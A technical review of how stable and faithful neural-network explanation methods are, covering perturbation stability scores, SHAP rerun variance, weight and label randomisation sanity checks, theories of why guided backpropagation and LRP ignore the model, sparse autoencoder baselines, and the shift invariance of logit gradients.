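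They altered about 70,000 images in five ways and applied four explainers to four standard networks. The score averages three comparisons of the heatmaps: structural similarity, which compares local patterns, rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the overlap of the 100 highest values. Mean retention was 34.5% for added noise, 30.9% for a 15-degree rotation, 1.0% for JPEG compression, 0.8% for brightening and 0.1% for a shift of 20 pixels. The supplement to the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives the rates for each network, which range as follows:

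| Change | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 70–73% | 12–29% | 63–91% |
| Rotation | 36–68% | 21–45% | 45–88% |
| JPEG compression | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% to 12% |
| Brightening | under 0.1% | under 0.1% to 9% | under 0.1% |
| Shift | under 0.1% | under 0.1% to 0.6% | under 0.1% |

The supplement's rates average 56% for noise and 49% for rotation, well above the main paper's means. The main paper also gives 553 as the smallest number of pairs left in any condition, but 0.1% of its 40,000 ImageNet images is only 40. It is also hard to believe that moderate JPEG compression changes the top class of more than 99.9% of ImageNet photographs for networks trained on ImageNet. A fault in processing the altered images seems more likely.

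Even with correct figures, a low retention rate creates a selection problem. The filter keeps the pairs for which the network's output moved least, so it favours flat regions, where explanations tend to be stable anyway. Suppose half of the images are easy, always keep their class and have a stability of 0.8, while the other half are hard and have a stability of 0.4. The average over all images is 0.6. If a tenth of the hard pairs keep their class, the average over the retained pairs is 0.76. A more fragile network that loses all the hard pairs scores 0.8, which is higher only because more of its pairs change class and are excluded. Comparing networks fairly requires a common set of images that all of them classify consistently.

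The filter also considers only the top class, so a pair stays in even if the network's confidence falls from 95% to 40%, as long as no other class overtakes it. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that later work also limit the change in confidence, which would make the comparison cleaner but leave even fewer pairs.

Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from activity in a late layer of the network, had the highest stability on all three datasets. The paper suggests that its coarse 7-by-7 grid makes it less sensitive to small disturbances. Rotation lowered scores more than noise did, but the comparison does not rotate the first heatmap to match the second, so a heatmap that correctly followed a rotated object would score lower.

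For COCO, the experimenters replaced each network's final layer with a new one for 80 classes and did no training on that dataset. If the new layer kept its random starting weights, as this description implies, the COCO predictions were meaningless. Yet integrated gradients scored 0.44 on COCO and 0.46 on ImageNet, and Grad-CAM scored 0.67 and 0.72. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that identical but incorrect attributions would score highly.

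### Rerunning SHAP on the same model and input

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one random seed for training the model and another for the explainer, which separated sampling noise from the effect of retraining. They ran KernelSHAP, which fills in absent features from a background sample of the training data, and drew a new sample of 50 or 100 cases for each run.

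In their leading example, a neural network confidently rejects a credit applicant. One run of the explainer gives savings, employment history and the length of the loan as the top three reasons. Another run, on the same network and applicant, gives three different ones: the current account, existing credit lines and credit history.

Even in a linear model, the choice of background sample can change how features rank. The model's marginal Shapley values are $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the feature's average in the background sample. Suppose two independent features each have a weight and standard deviation of 1, and their true attributions are 0.5 and 0.4. With a background of 100 cases, each average has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between the two attributions has a standard error of 0.14. A single run then ranks the features in the wrong order 24% of the time,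 and two runs with separately drawn backgrounds disagree 36% of the time. With 1,000 background cases, two runs disagree 2.5% of the time.

The explainer's seed caused more disagreement than retraining did on census data with 45,960 people, but retraining caused more on two small datasets with 988 and 392 cases. Hwang and colleagues explain that when the training set is large, retraining changes the model little, while the background sample remains small.

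Whether a change in the explanation was detected depended on the distance measure. The Euclidean distance between explanations was often close to zero even when the top three features changed. SHAP values for confident predictions fluctuated less, but they were also smaller, so features still changed rank.

Hwang and colleagues report that disagreement over the top three features often approached a random baseline. Their baseline scatters rankings around a shared order, and they chose the amount of scatter to match the variability they had observed. Some resemblance between the baseline and the results was therefore built in, which makes the finding less worrying than it sounds. A baseline that needs no tuning is to choose three features out of eight at random, twice and independently. The two choices have an average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) of 0.74.

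Reruns also make it possible to correct a stability score for the noise. Let $\hat E$ be the explainer's noisy estimate of $E$, and $V(x)$ the total variance of that estimate at $x$. If the estimates are unbiased and the runs independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat E(x) - \hat E(x')\|^2 = \|E(x) - E(x')\|^2 + V(x) + V(x') .$$

Two runs of the explainer on the same input $x$ produce explanations with an expected squared distance of $2V(x)$. The tester can therefore correct for noise by subtracting the average of the rerun distances at $x$ and $x'$ from the squared distance between their explanations. If that distance is 0.05 and the rerun distance is 0.04 at each input, only 0.01 is a real difference between the explanations. Fixing the explainer's seed can't replace this correction, because it makes reruns identical but leaves whatever error that seed produced in the explanation.

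### Three chest X-ray networks and two explainers

The choice of explainer affects the score even after sampling noise is removed. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, the stage of training that adjusts all its layers. To compare the networks on the same images, they used only the 2,430 of 3,354 that all three classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning. The score is the Jaccard index, which measures how much the highlighted regions overlap.

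| Explainer | InceptionV3 | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | **0.777** | 0.699 | 0.519 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.643 | **0.690** | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both relatives of Grad-CAM and use the same layer, but they combine its gradients differently. InceptionV3 is the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and the explainer together. They want researchers who make general claims about stability to test at least two explainers with different foundations, and they want regulators to require medical device makers to name the explainer they use.

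The evidence is weaker than the paper's phrase "complete architectural reversal" suggests. Only the top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last under both explainers. Within classes, the order of the top two changes only for pneumonia. InceptionV3 is ahead under both explainers for tuberculosis and lung opacity, and DenseNet201 is ahead under both for COVID-19 and normal X-rays. The averages give rare classes more weight, and tuberculosis gets over half the weight with only 4% of the test images. It accounts for all of InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM. Without the weighting, that lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting themselves class as negligible.

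The conclusion still holds, because every stability formula depends on the explainer as well as the model. Văduva and colleagues' results include a similar case. On the customer data, CatBoost ranked first among the three boosted models and XGBoost last with SHAP explanations, but the order was narrowly reversed with LIME explanations.

A higher overlap is also not clearly better here. Fine-tuning improved InceptionV3 by far the most, raising its F1 score from 0.77 to 0.97, but its LayerCAM heatmaps changed less than those of the other two networks. The features behind its correct answers may have stayed the same, or LayerCAM may have failed to show what the network learned. The overlap score would be equally high in both cases.

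## Randomising the model and the labels

A tester can check whether an explainer responds to what a network has learned by destroying that learning and explaining the same inputs again. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests and applied them to image classifiers. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels. Both change the learned function but keep the inputs and the architecture. If an explanation looks the same afterwards, it gives the user no information about what the original network had learned.

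### Replacing the weights layer by layer

The tester first computes the attribution for an input using the trained network. They then replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random values. Next they randomise the layer below as well, and so on until no trained weights are left. After each step they recompute the attribution for the same input and compare it with the original. Adebayo and colleagues called this cascading randomisation. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, with similar results.

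The main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and then randomised in 17 blocks. The other two were a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

They measured similarity in four ways: rank correlation of the signed attributions, rank correlation of their absolute values, structural similarity, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges. They used the last two only for ImageNet. To see what unrelated maps would score, they compared real maps for 50 images with random noise, and every average score was within 0.005 of zero.

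The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but those from guided backpropagation barely changed on any of the networks, even when every weight was random. This popular method works backwards through the network as the gradient does, but at each ReLU (a unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise) it also sets any negative gradient arriving from above to zero. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also barely changed. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The guided backpropagation map for the trained network was almost indistinguishable from the map for a completely random one.

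The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. The rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible.

The input itself can produce this result. Suppose an image of a digit has 80% black pixels, with value 0, and 20% white pixels, with value 1. For a linear model, gradient times input is zero on each black pixel and equals the weight on each white one. If two such models have unrelated random weights, equally likely to be positive or negative, their signed attributions have an average rank correlation of 0. The absolute values have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because in both maps all the black pixels tie for the lowest rank and all the white ones rank above them. Both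 maps of absolute values therefore show the same digit.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, which found that integrated gradients pass the randomisation test when the tester keeps the signs of the attributions. Discarding the signs can therefore make an attribution method look less sensitive to the model than it is.

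### Retraining on shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly permuted the training labels and trained the same architecture until it exceeded 95% accuracy on the training set. With shuffled labels, a network can reach this accuracy only by memorising the examples, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. They then generated explanations of this network's predictions on a set of test images, and did the same for a network trained on the true labels.

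| Explainer | Weights randomised | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, with more disconnected regions |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | signs change, outline stays | signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | changes, but still covers most of the digit |

The label test is closer to how explanations are used in practice than the weight test, because both of the networks it compares are fully trained. It checks whether an explanation depends on the relationship between images and labels. If a network's explanation of a diagnosis from a scan would look the same had the network been trained on random diagnoses, a doctor cannot use it to learn which signs indicate the disease.

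But a network that memorises digits still has to tell them apart, and it can do so only by their strokes, since the background is black in every image. A faithful explainer should therefore give some credit to the strokes under both sets of labels. Training on shuffled labels also takes a long time and needs specially chosen settings to converge, according to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023).

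### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no training data or classifier, so its output cannot explain a classifier's predictions. Adebayo and colleagues compared this output with heatmaps for Inception v3 and found that several heatmaps looked strikingly similar to it, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges often coincide with the object in the photograph, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the object will take a heatmap that highlights edges as confirmation.

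Even an untrained network can produce edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network that applies one small filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. In a one-dimensional version, let the filter be $(1, 1, -1)$ and let a row of pixels have brightness 1 up to some point and 3 after it. The filter gives 1 in the dark region and 3 in the bright one, so the ReLUs there are active. At the step it gives $1 + 1 - 3 = -1$, and that one ReLU switches off. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that reach it through active ReLUs, which is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ throughout both flat regions. Next to the step, one term is missing for each of three pixels, and the gradient reads

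$$\dots,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1,\ \dots$$

The map marks the edge even though the filter was arbitrary. In deep networks, the gradient changes with the weights, but it can also take on structure from the training data.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

The failure of guided backpropagation has a mathematical explanation, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out for networks with random weights. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image and $w$ a filter whose entries are independent normal draws with standard deviation $c$. The filter's ReLU is active only if $w \cdot y > 0$, so the active filters tend to resemble the patch. On average they point exactly in its direction:

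$$\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid w\cdot y > 0\,] = c\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

For $y = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 1$, the average active filter is $(0.48, 0.64)$.

The gradient is the sum of the active filters, each multiplied by a weight from the layer above. In a random network these weights are as often negative as positive, so the filters' resemblance to the patch cancels out, leaving noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights to zero. The remaining terms all resemble the patch, so their sum reproduces its pattern, though not its overall brightness. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for a good reconstruction when each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours.

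The class score hardly matters in this calculation because it affects only which upper weights are positive. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation on a trained VGG-16 network gave almost the same map whichever class they chose. The theory covers trained networks less completely because their filters are no longer random and may not respond at all to some patches, which then disappear from the map.

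Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause for a larger family of methods. These methods also work backwards from the output, but they pass down a "relevance" score instead of the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the best known. In one common version, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every vector in the same direction.

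A network with two units per layer shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that every layer applies

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Layers passed | Starting from class A | Starting from class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers the explanations for the two classes are nearly identical, and randomising the top layer would barely change them. In VGG-16, this version of LRP gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" in a photograph containing both animals.

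Sixt and colleagues tested eight methods of this kind on three networks, using 200 images, and only DeepLIFT depended properly on the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this interaction, its maps converged too, as the theory predicts. The matrix argument does not apply directly to guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLU makes the calculation nonlinear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that covers both kinds of method under weaker assumptions.

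### When a random network responds to the same pixels

These derivations show that some explainers lose information about the model. The experiments alone could not have shown this, because a trained network and a random one may respond to the same pixels, in which case a faithful explainer should return similar maps for both. A tester who sees only similar maps therefore cannot tell whether the explainer or the networks caused the similarity.

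Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, traced the problem to the choice of data. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else, so any network that responds to the image at all has to respond to the digit. ImageNet photographs are less extreme, but most of them show one centred object. In causal terms, the task affects both the images and the trained model, which makes it a confounder. To remove its influence, they average over tasks $t$:

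$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big],$$

where $S(x; M)$ is the explanation of model $M$ at $x$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. The original test corresponds to using only the usual task for each dataset.

They then designed tasks for which a trained network should differ visibly from a random one:

- For half of the MNIST images, they deleted the bottom of the digit and trained a network to recognise the damaged ones.
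- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes. The correct label was always that of the photograph from the first group, for example the espresso in a picture of an espresso and a baboon. The trained network was right 77% of the time.

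Guided backpropagation now passed the test. In the same image, it highlighted the shape for the network trained on shapes and the digit for the network trained on digits. In the paired photographs, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random network. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

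Their evidence consists of example maps for two explainers, without similarity scores. Even so, the maps are hard to reconcile with the idea that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether, though they do not conflict with the theory. A network trained on shapes need not learn filters that respond to digits, and patches that no filter responds to drop out of the map. Guided backpropagation may therefore show what the lower layers respond to without showing how the upper layers use it. The experiments also compared different networks, so they did not test the theory's main claim that the method gives the same map for different classes in one network.

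Other work also finds that the outcome depends on the setting. Binder and colleagues cite a study by Kokhlikyan and others in which the same explainers performed very differently when the network or task changed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects in a picture and reports that explanations of one such network, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

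### Starting from the top leaves much of the network intact

Blame is harder to assign when only part of the network is random. Binder and colleagues write the partly randomised network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ the random upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $g(\phi(x))$ cannot respond to it, whatever $g$ is. A faithful explainer must therefore assign that pixel zero attribution both before and after the randomisation. In a photograph of a lake, for example, the smooth water was irrelevant to VGG-16's lower layers and stayed irrelevant when the upper layers were randomised.

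Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer and add it to the output. Randomising the layer does not change this path. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. Because the network still behaved much as before, a faithful explanation should also have stayed similar.

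Their third argument applies without skip connections. Strong activity in the trained part tends to dominate the output even when the weights above are random. Suppose ten channels are exactly ten times as active as ten others, and every channel gets an independent random weight from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong channels make a positive contribution in total, the probability that the weak ones contribute at least as much is

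$$\frac12 - \frac{\arctan(10)}{\pi} \approx 0.03 .$$

When the tester randomises layers from the top down, the regions that activate the lower layers most will usually remain the most important ones. A large change in the maps after the first few steps is therefore no sign of a good explainer. An explainer still fails if its maps stay the same after the tester has randomised every layer. The tester can avoid most of the difficulty by starting from the bottom, or by comparing maps only after randomising the whole network.

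### Noise looks like sensitivity

Binder and colleagues also object to the way the test measures change. Structural similarity, which many users of the test rely on, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which brings this factor close to zero. An explainer that returns fresh random numbers for every network therefore gets a nearly perfect result. Rank correlation has the same weakness.

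A partly noisy explainer also benefits. If the true maps for two networks have a correlation of 0.6, and the explainer adds independent noise with the same variance as each map, the measured correlation is 0.3. The explainer looks more sensitive to the model only because it is less accurate. This may have favoured the gradient, which in deep ReLU networks varies so erratically from pixel to pixel that it resembles noise.

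Binder and colleagues suspected a problem because two kinds of test ranked attribution methods in opposite orders. They repeatedly replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded how fast the networks' confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but worse on the test that randomised the weights.

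This does not prove that guided backpropagation is the more faithful method. Blurring mainly removes edges and fine texture, so a map that traces edges will pick out the regions where blurring does most damage, whichever class the network predicts. An edge detector would be a useful control here too. Binder and colleagues accept that occlusion tests have weaknesses, including their use of unrealistic images. They agree that explanations should respond to the weights, but would use the similarity score only to decide whether an explainer responds at all, not to rank the explainers that do.

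### Measuring the rise in entropy

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tried to fix the weight test in two ways. Its smooth version first averages each explainer's maps over 50 altered inputs to reduce noise, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as expected. But the largest gap in structural similarity between explainers shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise it removed explains only a small part of the gap.

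The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. The tester randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes. If $e$ is the explanation of the trained network and $\hat e$ that of the random one, the score is

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \ln p_b .$$

To calculate the entropy $\xi$, the tester sorts the attribution values into $B$ bins and finds the share $p_b$ in each bin $b$. The entropy is low when most values are in one bin and highest when they are spread evenly. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a less informative and therefore more disordered explanation, so they count a high $q$ as good.

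Suppose that an image has 100 pixels and $B = 4$. For the trained network, 85 attributions fall into the bin around zero and 5 into each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.588. For the random network the counts are 40, 20, 20 and 20, and the entropy is 1.332. The score is then

$$q = \frac{1.332 - 0.588}{0.588} \approx 1.27 .$$

If an explainer returns pure noise, its output has about the same entropy both times, so it scores about 0. This corrects the main fault of the original test.

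The score can also mislead, because a histogram does not record which feature each value belongs to. Suppose we randomise a linear model by shuffling its weights. The gradient equals the weights, so it describes both models exactly, and the shuffle changes the value it assigns to almost every feature. But the set of values stays the same, so the histogram is unchanged and $q = 0$, the same score that noise gets.

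Hedström and colleagues compared ten explainers and a random control on four combinations of network and data. The rankings differed greatly from those of the original test, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad. This may be partly because guided backpropagation leaves out some of the background in a trained network but redraws the whole image in a random one, and a fuller picture can have higher entropy. The random control usually ranked lower than before, but it still beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP in some settings.

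They also checked how reliably each test behaved under small and large disturbances, in 16 combinations of task and explainers. One of the two new versions scored highest in every combination. The entropy version beat the original in 12, though often by less than the variation between runs. No explainer was consistently best, and every explainer's output changed to some degree when the network was fully randomised.

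### What a pass and a failure license

If an explainer returns similar maps for the trained and the random network, a user cannot tell from a map which network produced it. The map is therefore not evidence of what the network learned, whether the explainer or the network causes the similarity. This conclusion applies only to the randomised layers, the task tested and the aspect of the maps compared. For example, integrated gradients may fail the test on absolute values but still carry information in the signs.

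To conclude that the explainer ignores the model, the tester must also show that the two networks respond to different features, for example by covering parts of the image and recording both outputs, or by training on a task like the paired photographs. A derivation such as the one for guided backpropagation in random networks can also establish that the explainer ignores the model, within the derivation's assumptions.

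Passing the weight-randomisation test shows that an explanation depends on the model's weights, provided that reruns on the unchanged network give the same result, which rules out noise. An explanation can pass and still be wrong. If the gradient passes, so does the gradient with every sign reversed, and a loan applicant shown the reversed version would see each helpful factor marked as harmful.

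An explainer can pass both randomisation tests and have a high stability score without giving any information about which features the model uses. For example, the null explainer that returns the same random vector for every input is perfectly stable. If it used the network's weights as the seed for drawing that vector, any change in the weights would give a completely different vector, so it would also pass both randomisation tests.

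### Transformers and sparse autoencoders

Researchers still use the weight test to support new explainers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to HiT, an image classifier designed to let users see the importance of each patch. The correlations between absolute attributions before and after randomisation fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. This shows that the attribution maps depend on the weights, but the remaining similarity could come from the image, the architecture or the use of absolute values.

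*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports low correlations under three orders of randomisation and infers that the explanations depend heavily on the model. The exception was randomising the fourth layer alone, which left a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with about 0.1 for each of the other three layers. Without knowing how much the fourth layer's weights affect the output, one cannot tell whether the explainer missed a change or was correct to show none.

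The same control has caused a dispute about sparse autoencoders, which are used to study the inside of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activity of one layer from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, called a latent, stands for a concept. In an automatic check of this, one language model describes the texts that activate a latent, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active.

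In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The descriptions predicted activity about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals, especially in the larger models. Their accuracy fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

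One explanation is that the structure comes from the data. Suppose a word's code is a sparse mixture of underlying features, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a mixture of the same sparse features along new directions. An autoencoder can then find structure that was already in the text and survived the random layer. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random networks can make activity look sparser than the input, and leave open which effect matters more.

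In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, several commenters blamed the scoring. Many latents respond to a single word or part of a word, and a description such as "active on this word" is easy to write and predicts well when the latent is active. They cited an earlier experiment by the AI company Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights, which had also produced many single-word latents but few others that made sense.

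Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in deeper layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but stayed low in random models. They claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders find more in a trained model than in a random one.

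Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They held either its dictionary or the weights that activate its latents at or near random starting values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. However, one of the baselines still leaves room for a good deal of learning. It keeps each direction's cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

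Korznikov and colleagues avoided this difficulty with an experiment on artificial data. They built activity patterns from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on the patterns. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common.

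## How gradients pick up the structure of the data

The plain gradient passes the randomisation tests, so it depends on what a network has learned. But it can also show patterns in the training data that play no part in the prediction. This can happen because the number being explained contains information that the classifier discards, or because training leaves the network sensitive to parts of the input that matter only in other examples.

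### Adding one function to every logit

A classifier computes a logit $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

Gradient explanations usually differentiate the logit of the predicted class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that someone can change this gradient at will without changing the classifier. Take any function $g(x)$ and add it to every logit. Then

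$$\frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{f_i}}{e^g \sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i, \qquad \nabla (f_i + g) = \nabla f_i + \nabla g .$$

Every probability stays the same for every input, but every logit gradient changes by $\nabla g$.

For example, let there be two classes with $f_A = x_1$ and $f_B = -x_1$. The probability of class A is $1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$, which depends only on the first feature. At the input $(1, 1)$, three choices of $g$ give:

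| Added function $g$ | Logits of A and B | Probability of A | Gradient of A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 1, −1 | 0.88 | $(1, 0)$ |
| $5x_2$ | 6, 4 | 0.88 | $(1, 5)$ |
| $-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$ | 0, −2 | 0.88 | $(0, -1)$ |

With $g = 5x_2$, the second feature seems five times as important as the first, although it can never affect a probability. With the last choice, the only feature the classifier uses gets an attribution of zero.

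The shift can also make tests of explanations misleading. In the network with $g = 5x_2$, setting $x_2$ to zero lowers A's logit by 5 but doesn't change the probabilities. A deletion test that records logits would therefore confirm the wrong explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

### The density model inside a classifier

If logit gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks often trace the object in a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's answer starts from an older observation, that logits also define a probability density over inputs:

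$$p_\theta(x, y=i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z},$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the total equal 1. (The total must be finite, which it is for images because pixel values have a limited range.) Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the softmax probabilities. If the classes are equally common, then

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(x \mid y=i) = \nabla f_i(x) .$$

The logit gradient therefore points in the direction in which the implied density of class $i$ rises fastest. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, use an identity that separates the two kinds of information in it:

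$$\nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p_i(x) + \nabla \log p_\theta(x) .$$

The term $\nabla \log p_i$ concerns the choice of class, and $\nabla \log p_\theta$ concerns how common such inputs are, regardless of class. Adding $g$ to the logits changes only the density term, $\nabla \log p_\theta$. Even with $g = 0$, the gradient $(1, 0)$ in the example splits into $(0.24, 0)$ for the class and $(0.76, 0)$ for the density.

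Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that logit gradients look structured when the implied density of each class is close to the real one. Suppose that class A follows a normal distribution centred on $(1, 0)$ and class B one centred on $(-1, 0)$, with independent features of variance 1. The best possible classifier is then the one in the example, and the logits in the last row of the table imply exactly these densities. The gradient at $(1, 1)$ is $(0, -1)$ because $x_1$ is already at its typical value for class A and $x_2$ is too high. This gradient describes the data correctly, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the classifier distinguishes A from B.

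To test the hypothesis, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They improved the match with score matching, a technique that fits the gradient of a log density to that of the data without knowing the data's density. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 f_i(x) + \tfrac12 \|\nabla f_i(x)\|^2\Big],$$

where the trace of the second derivatives is negative if the logit tends to fall as one moves away from a real image. They estimated it by adding noise to the image and measuring the change in the logit. To worsen the match, they trained another network to increase the trace up to a limit. A further network had only a penalty on the length of the gradient.

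They then changed random images step by step to raise the logit of one class, and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised that class in the resulting images.

| Network | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59% |
| Better match (score matching) | 72.2% | 73% |
| Worse match | 74.9% | 16% |
| Gradient penalty only | 76.6% | 80% |

The gradient maps were clearest for the networks trained with score matching and the gradient penalty, and noisiest for the network with the worse match. The networks ranked in the same order when the experimenters blanked out the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured accuracy.

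These results fit the hypothesis, but smoothness could also explain them. Score matching includes a penalty on the gradient's length, and the network trained with only that penalty did just as well without trying to match a density. The ordinary network's implied density was also poor, since it was higher for noisy images than for real ones. A close match to the data's density therefore cannot fully explain why ordinary gradients show structure.

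They also found that gradients from the score-matched network identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This result bears more directly on whether the maps describe the model, because both networks had learned from the same photographs, and a map of where the objects are would help identify unimportant pixels for either one.

### Explaining something the shift cannot change

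The obvious reply is to stop explaining single logits. The gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j ,$$

and since the probabilities add up to 1, $\nabla g$ cancels. It also cancels in the difference between two logits. For all three networks in the example, the gradient of $\log p_A$ is $(0.24, 0)$ and that of $f_A - f_B$ is $(2, 0)$, so the second feature correctly gets zero. The log-probability gradient shrinks towards zero as a prediction becomes confident. The logit difference avoids this but requires the user to choose a class for comparison.

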